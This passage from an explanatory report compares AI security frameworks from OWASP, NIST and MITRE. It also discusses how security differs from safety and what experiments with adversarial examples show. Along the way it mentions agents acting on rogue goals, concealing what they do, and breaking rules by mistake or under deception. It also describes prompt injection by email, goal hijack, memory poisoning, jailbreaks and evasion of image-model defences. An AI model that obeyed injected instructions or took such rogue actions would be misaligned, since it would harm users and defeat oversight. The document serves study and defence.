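5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption: letting requests use too much computing power or money
7. Misinformation: wrong answers that people or other software act on
8. Hidden context exposure: revealing instructions and other material that users aren't meant to see
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the stores of text that a model searches for relevant passages
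10. Improper output handling: passing a model's output to other software without checking it

Several of the risks on OWASP's list need no attacker. A model can misinform people without anyone interfering, and an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill. NIST's AI 100-2 excludes inaccuracy for this reason, so OWASP uses "security" more broadly than NIST does. OWASP also defines prompt injection broadly. It can be as simple as a user asking a chatbot to ignore its safety guardrails, according to SC Media. A note on the vulnerability website of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes jailbreaking in the 2025 list as a subset of prompt injection.

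OWASP based earlier editions of its ranking on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 it also used incident data, according to the software security company ReversingLabs. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built automated classifiers that identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking, because OWASP did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people.

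Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams defend against it so heavily that few clean exploits reach a public database. This may be right, but the count would also be low if few people attempted the attack or if the databases rarely recorded it. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents.

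The three-to-one weighting doesn't fully explain the final order. If OWASP had averaged the ranks with those weights, prompt injection would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 at best. Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the incidents closely agreed, would have scored about 2 and taken first place. OWASP must therefore have used something other than plain ranks, perhaps the size of the lead in the vote. The ranking is good evidence that practitioners worry most about prompt injection, but much weaker evidence that it does the most harm.

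### The frameworks side by side

The table includes OWASP's separate list for agents, AI systems that can take actions as well as produce text.

| Framework | Sorts by | What stands beside security | Where privacy attacks go | Where jailbreaks go | Do ordinary software flaws count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Attacker's goal, then capability, knowledge and stage | Nothing, since it covers only attacks | Inside security, as one goal | Misuse, as another goal | No, apart from tampering in the model supply chain |
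| NIST AI 600-1 (2024) | Type of risk | Data privacy and ten other risks | Data privacy or information security | No entry of their own | Yes, if they expose an AI system |
| OWASP language-model list (2026) | Priority for developers | Nothing, but some entries need no attacker | Mainly sensitive information disclosure | Prompt injection | Yes, in software connected to the model |
| OWASP agent list (2025) | Priority for developers | Nothing, but some entries need no attacker | No entry, though leaks can follow from several | No entry, closest to goal hijack | Yes, in tools, credentials and code |
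| OWASP AI Exchange | When and how the threat arises, then impact | A separate part on AI privacy | Inside security, as losses of confidentiality | Threats through use, with prompt injection | Yes, if they threaten an AI asset |
| MITRE ATLAS (2026) | Attacker's steps | Nothing, since it covers only attacks | Mostly exfiltration | A technique of their own | Yes, as steps towards the AI system |
| Eticas (2026) | Type of risk | Privacy and eight other categories | Privacy and Confidentiality | No category, closest to Security and Misuse | No category of their own |

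The broad risk lists, from NIST's profile and Eticas, make privacy a separate category alongside security. The two frameworks that cover only attacks treat privacy loss as a result of an attack. Scope explains much of this disagreement, because a list that includes accidental leaks can't put them all under attacks. Scope explains less of the disagreement about jailbreaks, which NIST and OWASP both treat as attacks. NIST groups them by the attacker's goal, and OWASP groups them by the attacker's method.

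### What agents added in 2025 and 2026

AI 100-2 covers agent security in less than a page. OWASP and MITRE have since added much more. OWASP published its top ten for agents in December 2025, and Invicti notes that the 2026 language-model list separates its scope from that of the agent list. The language-model list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agent list covers a model that acts, with tools and a memory that lasts between sessions.

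*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links six of its ten entries to named incidents. The first entry is goal hijack, in which hidden prompts or other malicious content change what the agent is trying to do. The second is tool misuse, in which an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. For example, an assistant that is allowed to send email might send the payroll file to a stranger. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives ambiguous prompts and excessive permissions as causes alongside poisoned inputs, so tool misuse can also happen by accident.

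Memory poisoning covers attacks like MemGhost, which plant false material in what an agent remembers or looks up. MITRE has separate entries for poisoning an agent's memory and poisoning a single conversation. In AI 100-2, poisoning happens during training, but the word now also covers these attacks on an agent's memory and conversations.

MITRE's September 2025 release added fifteen techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all relevant to agents, including finding credentials in an agent's settings and sending data out through its tools. Zenity, a security vendor, contributed another in early 2026, which covers attackers using existing AI service connections to avoid notice. MITRE (2026) also mapped attack patterns on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant in the MemGhost memory test, to look for the techniques attackers depend on most.

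Some of the new entries have little to do with intruders. The last item on OWASP's agent list, rogue agents, covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The example given there is a failure at Replit, a coding platform.

The frameworks also differ on whether agents need their own category. OWASP has a separate list for agents, while MITRE adds agent techniques to its existing tactics. Eticas lists "Agentic AI" beside Security and Misuse, so an attack on an agent could fit more than one category. The AI Exchange treats agents as software and applies all its existing advice to them. It also describes Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the three conditions for an agent to leak sensitive data: text from the attacker reaches the model, the model or a connected agent has access to the data, and one of them can send the data out. The firm's assistant meets all three conditions, and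 removing any one of them would prevent the leak.

### Who writes the frameworks, and how they change

NIST's taxonomy draws on a literature review, conversations with experts, its authors' own research and comments on a draft. NIST doesn't claim that it covers everything, since one preprint server alone gained more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. Hundreds of people contributed to each of OWASP's top-ten lists. The AI Exchange has more than 70 selected authors, who update it continuously and have contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen companies for their help, including five banks and several security vendors.

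Specialists are well placed to judge whether an attack is possible and what it requires, because a working demonstration can settle both questions, but they are less able to judge how common it is. Agreement between the frameworks is also weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the same people work on several of them. Apostol Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote AI 100-2, were on the expert review board for OWASP's agent list. So was Michael Bargury of Zenity, the company that worked with MITRE on the agent techniques.

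Many contributors also have a commercial interest. When OWASP (2026) announced the new language-model list, Bargury recommended that companies start with excessive agency, which had risen from sixth place to third. His company, Zenity, sells security for AI agents. Vendors see many attacks and often know more about them than anyone else, but they benefit when a list emphasises problems their products address. Critics of the ranking include Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, who told ReversingLabs that restricting agents would limit their ability to find and close their own security gaps.

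MITRE's ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. It had 84 techniques by November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and about 101 techniques and 57 case studies by May 2026. During this period, MITRE also made submissions easier and updates more frequent. The growth may therefore reflect faster cataloguing as well as more attacks, which makes it a poor measure of how much more dangerous AI has become.

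OWASP's numbering also changes between editions. The label LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026, so a company that tags incidents with these labels has to record the edition as well. The 2026 list has an appendix that maps its entries to specific versions of nine other frameworks, which should make it easier to convert labels between frameworks.

Model theft had its own entry in OWASP's first language-model list, as Malware News' *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0* records. The 2026 list instead includes model cloning under unbounded consumption, as one possible result, because cloning takes a large number of queries.

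## Where security ends and safety, robustness and misuse begin

NIST leaves accidents out of its classification of attacks, OWASP ranks misinformation as a security risk, and the MIT repository has overlapping categories for security, robustness and misuse. These differences stem from an older question about how security differs from safety. In AI, "safety" can mean preventing accidents or preventing any serious harm, including harm from attacks. Researchers have proposed three tests for separating security from safety, based on whether someone intended the harm, who or what suffers it, and which defences would help.

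Three cases show where the tests agree and where they don't:

- An office assistant reads an email containing hidden instructions, obeys them, and forwards a client's file to the sender.
- A user jailbreaks a public chatbot and gets instructions for building a bomb.
- A self-driving car's camera misreads a stop sign, in one version because someone has put stickers on it and in another because of snow.

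The email case resembles EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

### Whether someone intended the harm

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the simplest test. It defines safety as avoiding unintended harm, and security as resisting intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. By these definitions, the hidden instructions, the jailbreak and the stickers are security problems, and the snow is a safety problem.

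The best argument for this test is that defences against accidents often fail against deliberate attacks. Lin and colleagues give an example from communications. A sender can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message, so that the receiver can detect changes caused by noise on the line. But an attacker who alters the message can also calculate a new checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

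Intent also changes how to estimate the risk, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain. Suppose that a certain odd phrase makes the assistant send a file to the wrong address, and that one ordinary email in a million contains it. A firm that receives 50,000 emails a year would expect this accident once in twenty years. An attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in the next email. Safety engineers therefore usually try to reduce the average loss over the inputs a system is likely to meet, while security engineers try to reduce the worst loss an attacker can cause:

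- Safety: choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ, x) over ordinary inputs x
- Security: choose θ to minimise the maximum of L(θ, x) over all inputs x that an attacker could supply

Here θ stands for the model's learned parameters and L for the loss when the model receives input x. A system can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Qi, Huang and colleagues think this is true of much safety training, which reduces accidental harm, but jailbreaks bypass it.

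One objection to the test is that intent is often unknown. The stickers might be the work of a saboteur or of someone advertising a band. Chatbot users also type hostile prompts out of curiosity or for fun, and Qi, Huang and colleagues accept that such cases are a grey area. The test still works for a list of possible risks, because planning for attacks in general doesn't require knowing a particular person's motive. It is less help to someone who has to label an incident that has already happened.

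The same flaw can cause failures by accident or under attack. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, give the example of a rule that refunds above $50 need approval. A fraudster can trick an agent into breaking the rule, or the agent can break it by mistake. The wording is the same in both cases, so whether it is a security rule or a safety rule depends on which source of risk the analyst has in mind. They argue that forcing each requirement into a single category "obscures more than it clarifies".

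Intent also doesn't reliably separate attacks from misuse. A fraudster who asks a chatbot without safeguards to write a phishing email misuses it deliberately but doesn't attack it. Lin and colleagues' definition of security would exclude this case because it covers only attacks on the system, but they list preventing the deliberate use of chatbots for disinformation as a security task. Someone can also attack a chatbot without misusing it, for example by jailbreaking it out of curiosity and deleting the answer.

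### Who or what suffers the harm

Safety engineers draw the line differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing its surroundings from harming the system. This test usefully covers harm caused by systems that work exactly as intended. A threat model would miss such harm because it starts from an attacker.

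The email case involves both kinds of harm. The message takes over the assistant, which is a security failure, and the assistant then exposes the client's file, which harms someone outside the system. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, note that incident reports in ordinary cybersecurity assume a clear attacker and a clear victim, the system's operator. Here the firm is the operator, but the client may lose more.

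The test is harder to apply to the car. A crash hurts the same passengers and pedestrians whether stickers or snow caused it, so looking at who was hurt can't separate the two. The source of the disturbance doesn't help much either, because stickers and snow are both part of the car's surroundings. Khlaaf describes the sources of security risk as "often adversarial" agents or conditions, which on a literal reading could include snow. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, a proposal about Chinese technical vocabulary, uses a similar contrast but limits security to threats such as attackers and unauthorised access. That puts the snow under safety, but only by making the test depend on intent again.

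Jailbreaks are the hardest attacks to classify because they may have no victim inside the system. The user gets what they wanted, the chatbot keeps running, and nobody has stolen anything from the provider. Khlaaf therefore regards probing a language model for harmful answers as safety work, even though AI companies call it "red teaming". In cybersecurity, where the term comes from, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond, whereas looking for prompts that produce harmful text is closer to stress testing.

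Qi, Huang and colleagues argue that a jailbreak damages a system's integrity even if the answer is useless, because the guardrail is part of the system. They were responding to critics of jailbreak research, who had argued that the bomb instructions people got from chatbots were too naive to be dangerous. Studying the guardrail separately from the harm also prepares developers for more capable models, whose answers may be much more dangerous.

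This reply could turn any broken rule into a security failure. If a shop told its chatbot never to recommend a competitor and a customer got round that rule, few people would call it a security breach. One possible limit is CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which requires a violation of a security policy. The provider would then have to say which of its rules are security policies. The argument of Qi, Huang and colleagues seems strongest for agents, whose guardrails may protect files and bank accounts, and weaker for chatbots that can only produce text.

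*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates safety failures from jailbreaks by having testers send a plain harmful request, then a version altered by a technique such as role-play or encoding. If the chatbot gives bomb instructions in response to the plain request, that is a safety failure. If it refuses the plain request but answers the altered one, the jailbreak has worked. This procedure sorts failures by the method used, so it doesn't require a victim or knowledge of the user's motive.

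Agents create a further difficulty when a trusted user gives the dangerous order. An employee might, for example, tell the assistant to send a client's file to a private address. Pustozerova and colleagues say that whether this is a security incident depends on the threat model. The firm would treat the request as a breach if it had planned for dishonest staff, but as authorised if it had planned only for outsiders.

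### Which defences would help

A third way to sort risks is by their remedies. Qi, Li and colleagues do this in their survey of agents, though they accept Lin and colleagues' definitions of safety and security. They group security with privacy because both rely on access rules, encryption and monitoring, and safety with robustness because both rely on enforcing constraints and training for difficult conditions.

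The MIT repository pairs privacy with security, which looks odd if one sorts risks by cause. The best argument for the pairing is probably that the two can share remedies. Access rules, for example, protect a client's file from both a thief and a careless colleague. Grouping problems by remedy also helps an organisation work out which specialists to call.

For the stickers, the remedy test and the intent test give different results. A car company would respond to stickers and snow in similar ways, by training on more varied images, detecting unfamiliar inputs, and making the car slow down when it cannot reliably interpret the camera image. The survey accordingly treats natural changes and hostile inputs as two forms of robustness. The remedies are not identical, though, because training against adversarial examples can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, as Qi, Huang and colleagues point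 out. Making a car better at handling stickers could therefore make it worse in ordinary conditions.

Many defences also belong to both groups. The survey discusses prompt injection in both its safety half and its security half, and does the same with sandboxing (running an agent's actions in an isolated environment) and least privilege (giving the agent no more access than it needs). Qi, Li and colleagues explain that prompt injection belongs in the security half because it can lead to stolen credentials and leaked data. That is reasonable, but it sorts the attack by its consequences instead of its remedy.

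Another problem is that an attack's category can depend on the preferred remedy. If the remedy for the malicious email is a model that ignores hidden instructions, the email is a robustness problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which draws on eleven real attacks, argues that better models are not enough and that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the important rules outside it. On that view, the same email is an access control problem and belongs under security.

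Some remedies work whatever the cause. Hong and colleagues studied checks written in ordinary code that run before an agent acts. They found that code could enforce 74% of the security and safety rules in three test suites, and that 95% of the enforceable rules needed only simple checks. For example, a firm could allow client files to go only to addresses on that client's record. This would stop a file from going to the wrong address whether the assistant had followed the hidden instruction or confused two people called J. Smith. Better models also help, but less reliably. In one of the test suites, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%.

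### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the tests to each case, with the MIT repository and NIST's AI 100-2 for comparison.

| | Hidden instructions | Jailbreak | Stickers | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Security | Security | Security | Safety |
| Victim | Security, then safety | Safety, or security if the guardrail counts as a victim | Security, then safety | Safety |
| Remedy | Security and privacy, or robustness if the fix is a better model | Mostly safety and robustness | Safety and robustness | Safety and robustness |
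| MIT repository | Security or privacy | Security, or misuse if the entry is mainly about the bomb | Security or robustness | Robustness |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attack on privacy | Attack for the purpose of misuse | Attack on integrity | Not covered |

Of the four events, only the snow is classified in much the same way under every test. NIST in effect combines two of the tests, using intent to decide what to cover and then sorting the attacks by the attacker's goal. This gives the other three events a clear place but leaves out the snow. The MIT repository covers all four events, but three of them could go in either of two categories.

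### Managing safety and security together

Although the boundary is uncertain, Qi, Huang and colleagues want organisations to name each kind of risk explicitly while managing both together. They worry that a law on "AI safety" could leave out attacks if legislators meant the term broadly but officials read it narrowly. Similarly, medical device manufacturers already had to follow risk management rules, but in 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity.

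Zhao notes that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and proposes a separate word for security. The car industry already has separate standards for the two. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system's limits when nothing is faulty, such as when a camera works poorly in snow, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers vehicle cybersecurity.

Zhao also shows how safety and security can interact. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its car is safe because it has dealt with every hazard it identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could change how the car's sensors work and make that argument false. Reviewers who see only an *anquan* problem may ask for a better list of hazards, but not for a threat model or evidence that the signature check works. Zhao concludes that people need to separate safety from security before they can study how one affects the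 other.

*Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) goes further and says that for agents the distinction between security and alignment "collapses". An attacker can turn a well-meaning agent into a weapon by poisoning its memory, and an agent that is well protected from outsiders may still pursue harmful goals of its own. These examples are good reasons to defend against both dangers in one system, but they don't show that the dangers are the same. Only the first requires an outsider, and the proposed design still uses different names for defending against attackers and keeping the agent's goals stable.

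Security can also be treated as part of safety. Khlaaf suggests that where harm is the main concern, a safety assessment can often include the threat models, because an attack is one kind of hazard. This works well for the car but less well for a stolen model, because the theft may hurt only the model's owner, and a team focused on danger to the public could give it little attention.

### One category or several tags

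Anyone building a database of risks or incidents has to decide whether each entry gets one category or several. The MIT coders gave each risk one category, while NIST's index lists an attack under every goal it can serve. This choice can change the results greatly, even with only the four events in this section.

| Method | Security | Safety or robustness | Privacy | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
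| One category, by intent | 3 | 1 | – | – | 4 |
| One category, by remedy | 1 | 3 | – | – | 4 |
| Several tags | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

In the remedy row, the email falls under security, on the assumption that access rules are the fix. In the last row, the email is tagged as security and privacy, the jailbreak as security and misuse, the stickers as security and robustness, and the snow as robustness alone.

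If each event gets one category, the totals add up and are easy to chart, but security accounts for either 75% or 25% of the same events, depending on how coders classify them. If an event can have several tags, the database shows that three of the four events involved an attack and that one of those three also exposed private information. The shares then add up to 175%, so they can't be parts of a whole. A category can also grow because coders have started applying tags more freely.

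The choice also affects who deals with a problem. If a firm files the email only under privacy, its privacy officer may inform the client while the assistant remains vulnerable to the next message. If the firm files it only under security, the technical staff may fix the assistant but nobody may tell the client. Using both tags involves both teams, but each may assume the other is in charge. A sensible compromise is to allow several tags for an incident and make one person responsible for it.

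Reporting duties can depend on the same distinction. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromised system alone does not trigger this duty, so a flaw like EchoLeak falls under it only if it leads to harm of the kind the Act defines. A company that recorded only attack techniques could overlook an incident it had to report, but recording only harms would leave out the attacks it had stopped in time.

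Legal responsibility is less settled, partly because there is no agreed best practice for preventing jailbreaks. Qi, Huang and colleagues explain that in the United States, a company with no guardrails could be liable if its model's failure caused real harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user broke through the guardrails, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. A provider therefore has a reason to blame a harmful answer on an attack, while an injured person has a reason to call it a safety failure. The label in a database could affect what evidence the company kept, though it wouldn't decide the case.

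Tags work best when each answers a separate question. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* treats hazards and attacks as complementary, so the same case can have bomb-making as its hazard and role-play as its attack. An incident database could add fields for who suffered harm and whether anyone intended it, and allow "unknown" as an answer. This would avoid much of the argument over the stickers on the sign, because a coder could record that someone altered it without guessing why.

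More fields mean more work and more chances for coders to disagree. They can also reveal who filed a report. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a rare combination of categories can identify the organisation involved, even if the report doesn't name it. For example, if only one company had self-driving cars in a certain city, a public record tagged with the city, the camera and the stickers would identify that company.

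## What experiments on adversarial examples show

Researchers have tested image classifiers against adversarial examples for more than a decade, much longer than they have tested chatbots against jailbreaks. These experiments are unusually exact because the tester sets a limit on how much the attacker may change each image, then counts the classifier's mistakes. People cite this count as evidence about both security and robustness.

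### Measuring the worst case

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. The tester limits how far an attacker may change these values. Under the most common limit, written ℓ∞ = 8/255, each value can go up or down by at most 8, so a red value of 200 must stay between 192 and 208. Another limit, ℓ2, caps the combined size of all the changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

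Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal of a robust model into one formula:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change to the image, and S the set of changes within the limit. As before, θ stands for the model's parameters and L for its loss, here a measure of how wrong the model's label is. The part in brackets is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on one image. E averages this over all images, and the developer looks for the parameters that minimize this average. Because the formula averages over images, a model can score well and still fail badly on a few of them.

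There are far too many allowed changes to try them all, so testers usually search with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random allowed change and calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. It then moves every value slightly in the direction that increases the loss, brings any that have passed the limit back within it, and repeats these steps many times.

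Adversarial training is a defence that uses the same search. The developer attacks the training images and trains the model on the altered versions with their correct labels. Raff, Benaroch and Farris write in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that this can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 clean images correctly (95% clean accuracy) and 60 after the attack (60% robust accuracy). The attack caused errors on 35 of the 95 images, a success rate of 37%. The 60% is an upper limit, because a better search might find harmful changes to some of the remaining 60 images.

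### Results so far

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They thought secure neural networks were "within reach". By October 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had reached 65.87% against attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

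*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaders as of July 2026. The leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but for some models it shows the original paper's figure because that paper used a slightly stronger attack. The results are therefore not strictly comparable with those from 2017.

| Test | Limit on changes | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Its robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
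|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The first two rows use the same photographs but differ by 12 points in robust accuracy, so a robust accuracy figure is of little use unless the threat model is stated. All four leading models date from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer on the leaderboard. Progress on this problem seems to have slowed, or researchers have moved on to others.

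Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Part of the gap between robust models and the best ordinary ones comes from differences in design and training data. But when Bunzel compared the ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust versions were still 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

A defence can do well in a test because the model is robust or because the attack was weak. PGD searches for harmful changes by following the direction that increases the loss. Some defences obscure that direction by adding randomness or making the model's output change abruptly, which stops the search even though harmful changes still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes this problem and reports attacks that got past seven of nine defences accepted at a major machine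 learning conference that year.

An adaptive evaluation avoids this mistake by fitting the attack to the defence. If the defence cleans each image before classifying it, the tester can often ignore the cleaning step when calculating how to change the image. If the defence is random, the tester averages over many runs. If the output changes too abruptly for gradients to help, the tester can use a search that only compares the model's outputs for different inputs.

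Almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of the defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks, but some had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Others had searched for inputs that maximised a quantity that didn't track whether the model made a mistake, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and all but one of the teams they contacted acknowledged that the attacks worked.

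*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 researchers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. The study also tested whether AI agents could break defences. In its final version, it reports that the agents broke 87% of those written as teaching exercises and 37% of those from real research code. Tramèr and colleagues' earlier claim that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" now looks too strong.

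Robust accuracy is measured only against the attacks that have been tried, so a stronger attack could lower it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, suggest checking whether a model seems more robust against white-box attacks than black-box ones. If it does, the test was probably incomplete, because an attacker who knows more about the model should do at least as well as one who knows less.

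### A security result or a robustness result

The leading CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack, so for about 18% of images a small change turns a correct answer into a wrong one. This is a security result because an attacker could exploit it, and also a robustness result because it suggests that the model depends on fragile features of the image. Mądry and colleagues drew both conclusions in a single sentence, mentioning the security implications and adding that models "are not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner".

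Raff and colleagues attribute the fragility to ordinary models learning any pattern that helps them predict the label, including weak ones that a small change can destroy. For example, a model might rely on a faint texture that is common in photographs of cats but isn't part of what makes something a cat. Robust models give up many of these patterns, which would explain why they lose accuracy on clean images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, similarly describes adversarially trained models as tending to use only features strongly correlated with the label.

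But high robust accuracy doesn't show that a model is robust in general. The same review notes that adversarial training mainly protects against the kinds of attack used in training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of robust ImageNet classifiers, warns against assuming that they sort images the way people do. The MIT repository's robustness category also covers missing skills and unfamiliar conditions, which a test with small pixel changes doesn't measure.

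An experiment on adversarial examples can't show whether its result belongs under security or robustness, because the tester plays the attacker and nobody has a real motive to attack. The result belongs under security if researchers then ask who could make these changes and with what resources, and under robustness if they ask what the model has learned.

Raff and colleagues would separate security from robustness in practice. Robustness is the model's own resistance to attack, while security includes the whole process around the model, so a fragile model can be part of a fairly secure system. For example, the building-supply firm could leave its mail filter as it is and require a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details.

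### Whether real attackers do this

Gilmer and colleagues objected that most research on defences had little to do with real threats. They found no compelling example of a product that someone would want to attack using only changes too small for people to notice. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers create images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The usual limits on the size of a change also don't match what people notice well. Shifting an image by one pixel is hardly noticeable but usually counts as a large change.

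Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. Hyrum Anderson also co-wrote NIST's taxonomy of attacks, so the criticism came from within the field. The researchers found no incidents involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database. They then studied about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and when the researchers looked more closely at some of the rest, they found tricks known for decades.

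In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The teams in first and third place, which used 320 and 608 queries, relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The phishing emails padded with text from a sportswear newsletter or a romance novel didn't require calculating gradients either.

This evidence may miss successful attacks. An incident database contains only what people notice and report, which may exclude attacks designed to be invisible. The phishing sample included only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot yet prove their claim about real attackers.

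The same criticism appears in work on network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that real attackers lack white-box access to the detection models, and that outsiders are not supposed to be able to query these systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often study a model alone when in practice it is one part of a larger system.

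If attacks are rare, robustness may not be worth the loss in accuracy. Raff and colleagues calculate the break-even point for a model with accuracy A when a share p of its inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that attacks have no effect on the robust one, and that all mistakes are equally bad. The robust model is then worth using only if it loses less than A × p in accuracy. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, that is 0.95 points, so the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate.

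The ImageNet models lose much more accuracy than that. Bunzel's average loss of 8.5 points, from a typical accuracy of 83%, would be worthwhile only if at least about one input in ten were an attack. If a successful attack did ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point would fall to about one input in ninety. Both figures leave out training costs and overstate the benefit of the robust models, since even the best ImageNet model fails on over a third of attacked images.

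The small-change test can show that an attack is possible, but it doesn't measure how likely the attack is, and risk depends on both. Defenders of the test can rightly reply that it is meant to measure a worst case, not a typical attacker. Anyone with more freedom can also make small changes, so a model that fails the test is vulnerable to them too, provided they know as much about the model as the test assumes. For this reason, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

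People now ask chatbots whether a photograph is genuine or which of several products to buy. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images in ways people can't see, so that the AI model responded to something other than what the user saw. The user gets a confident answer about the wrong image and has no reason to doubt it. Many of these attacks would fail if the user noticed the change, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find a case like that in 2018.

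Zhang and colleagues tested six commercial models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They made hundreds of attempts to get the models to misidentify people or accept forbidden images, with success rates between 22% and 100%. Without access to the models' internals, they worked out the image changes on public models, using methods known for years. This weakens the objection that real attackers lack white-box access, at least for models that read images, but it is not evidence that criminals are carrying out such attacks.

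### Why language models are harder to test

Rando and colleagues argue that the move from image classifiers to language models has made attacks harder to define, defend against and measure. They first made this argument in February 2025. The title of the 2026 conference version is blunter and says the field "Is Not Making Any Progress".

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may do | Make changes within a fixed limit | Write almost anything, and sometimes retrain the model |
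| What counts as success | A wrong label | A "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition |
| How to find strong attacks | Gradient search | Often human ingenuity |
| Who decides whether it worked | A comparison with the correct label | Often another language model |
| Whether others can repeat the test | Usually, with a published model | Often not, because companies update models without notice |

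The first row differs because a test on images needs a limit on how much the attacker can change the picture. Without one, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the label "dog" would be correct. Bomb instructions are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so there is no natural limit on the prompt.

Using a language model as the judge can also make a defence look better than it is. If the defence uses a filter similar to the judge, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, so the defence can get a nearly perfect score while still letting harmful answers through.

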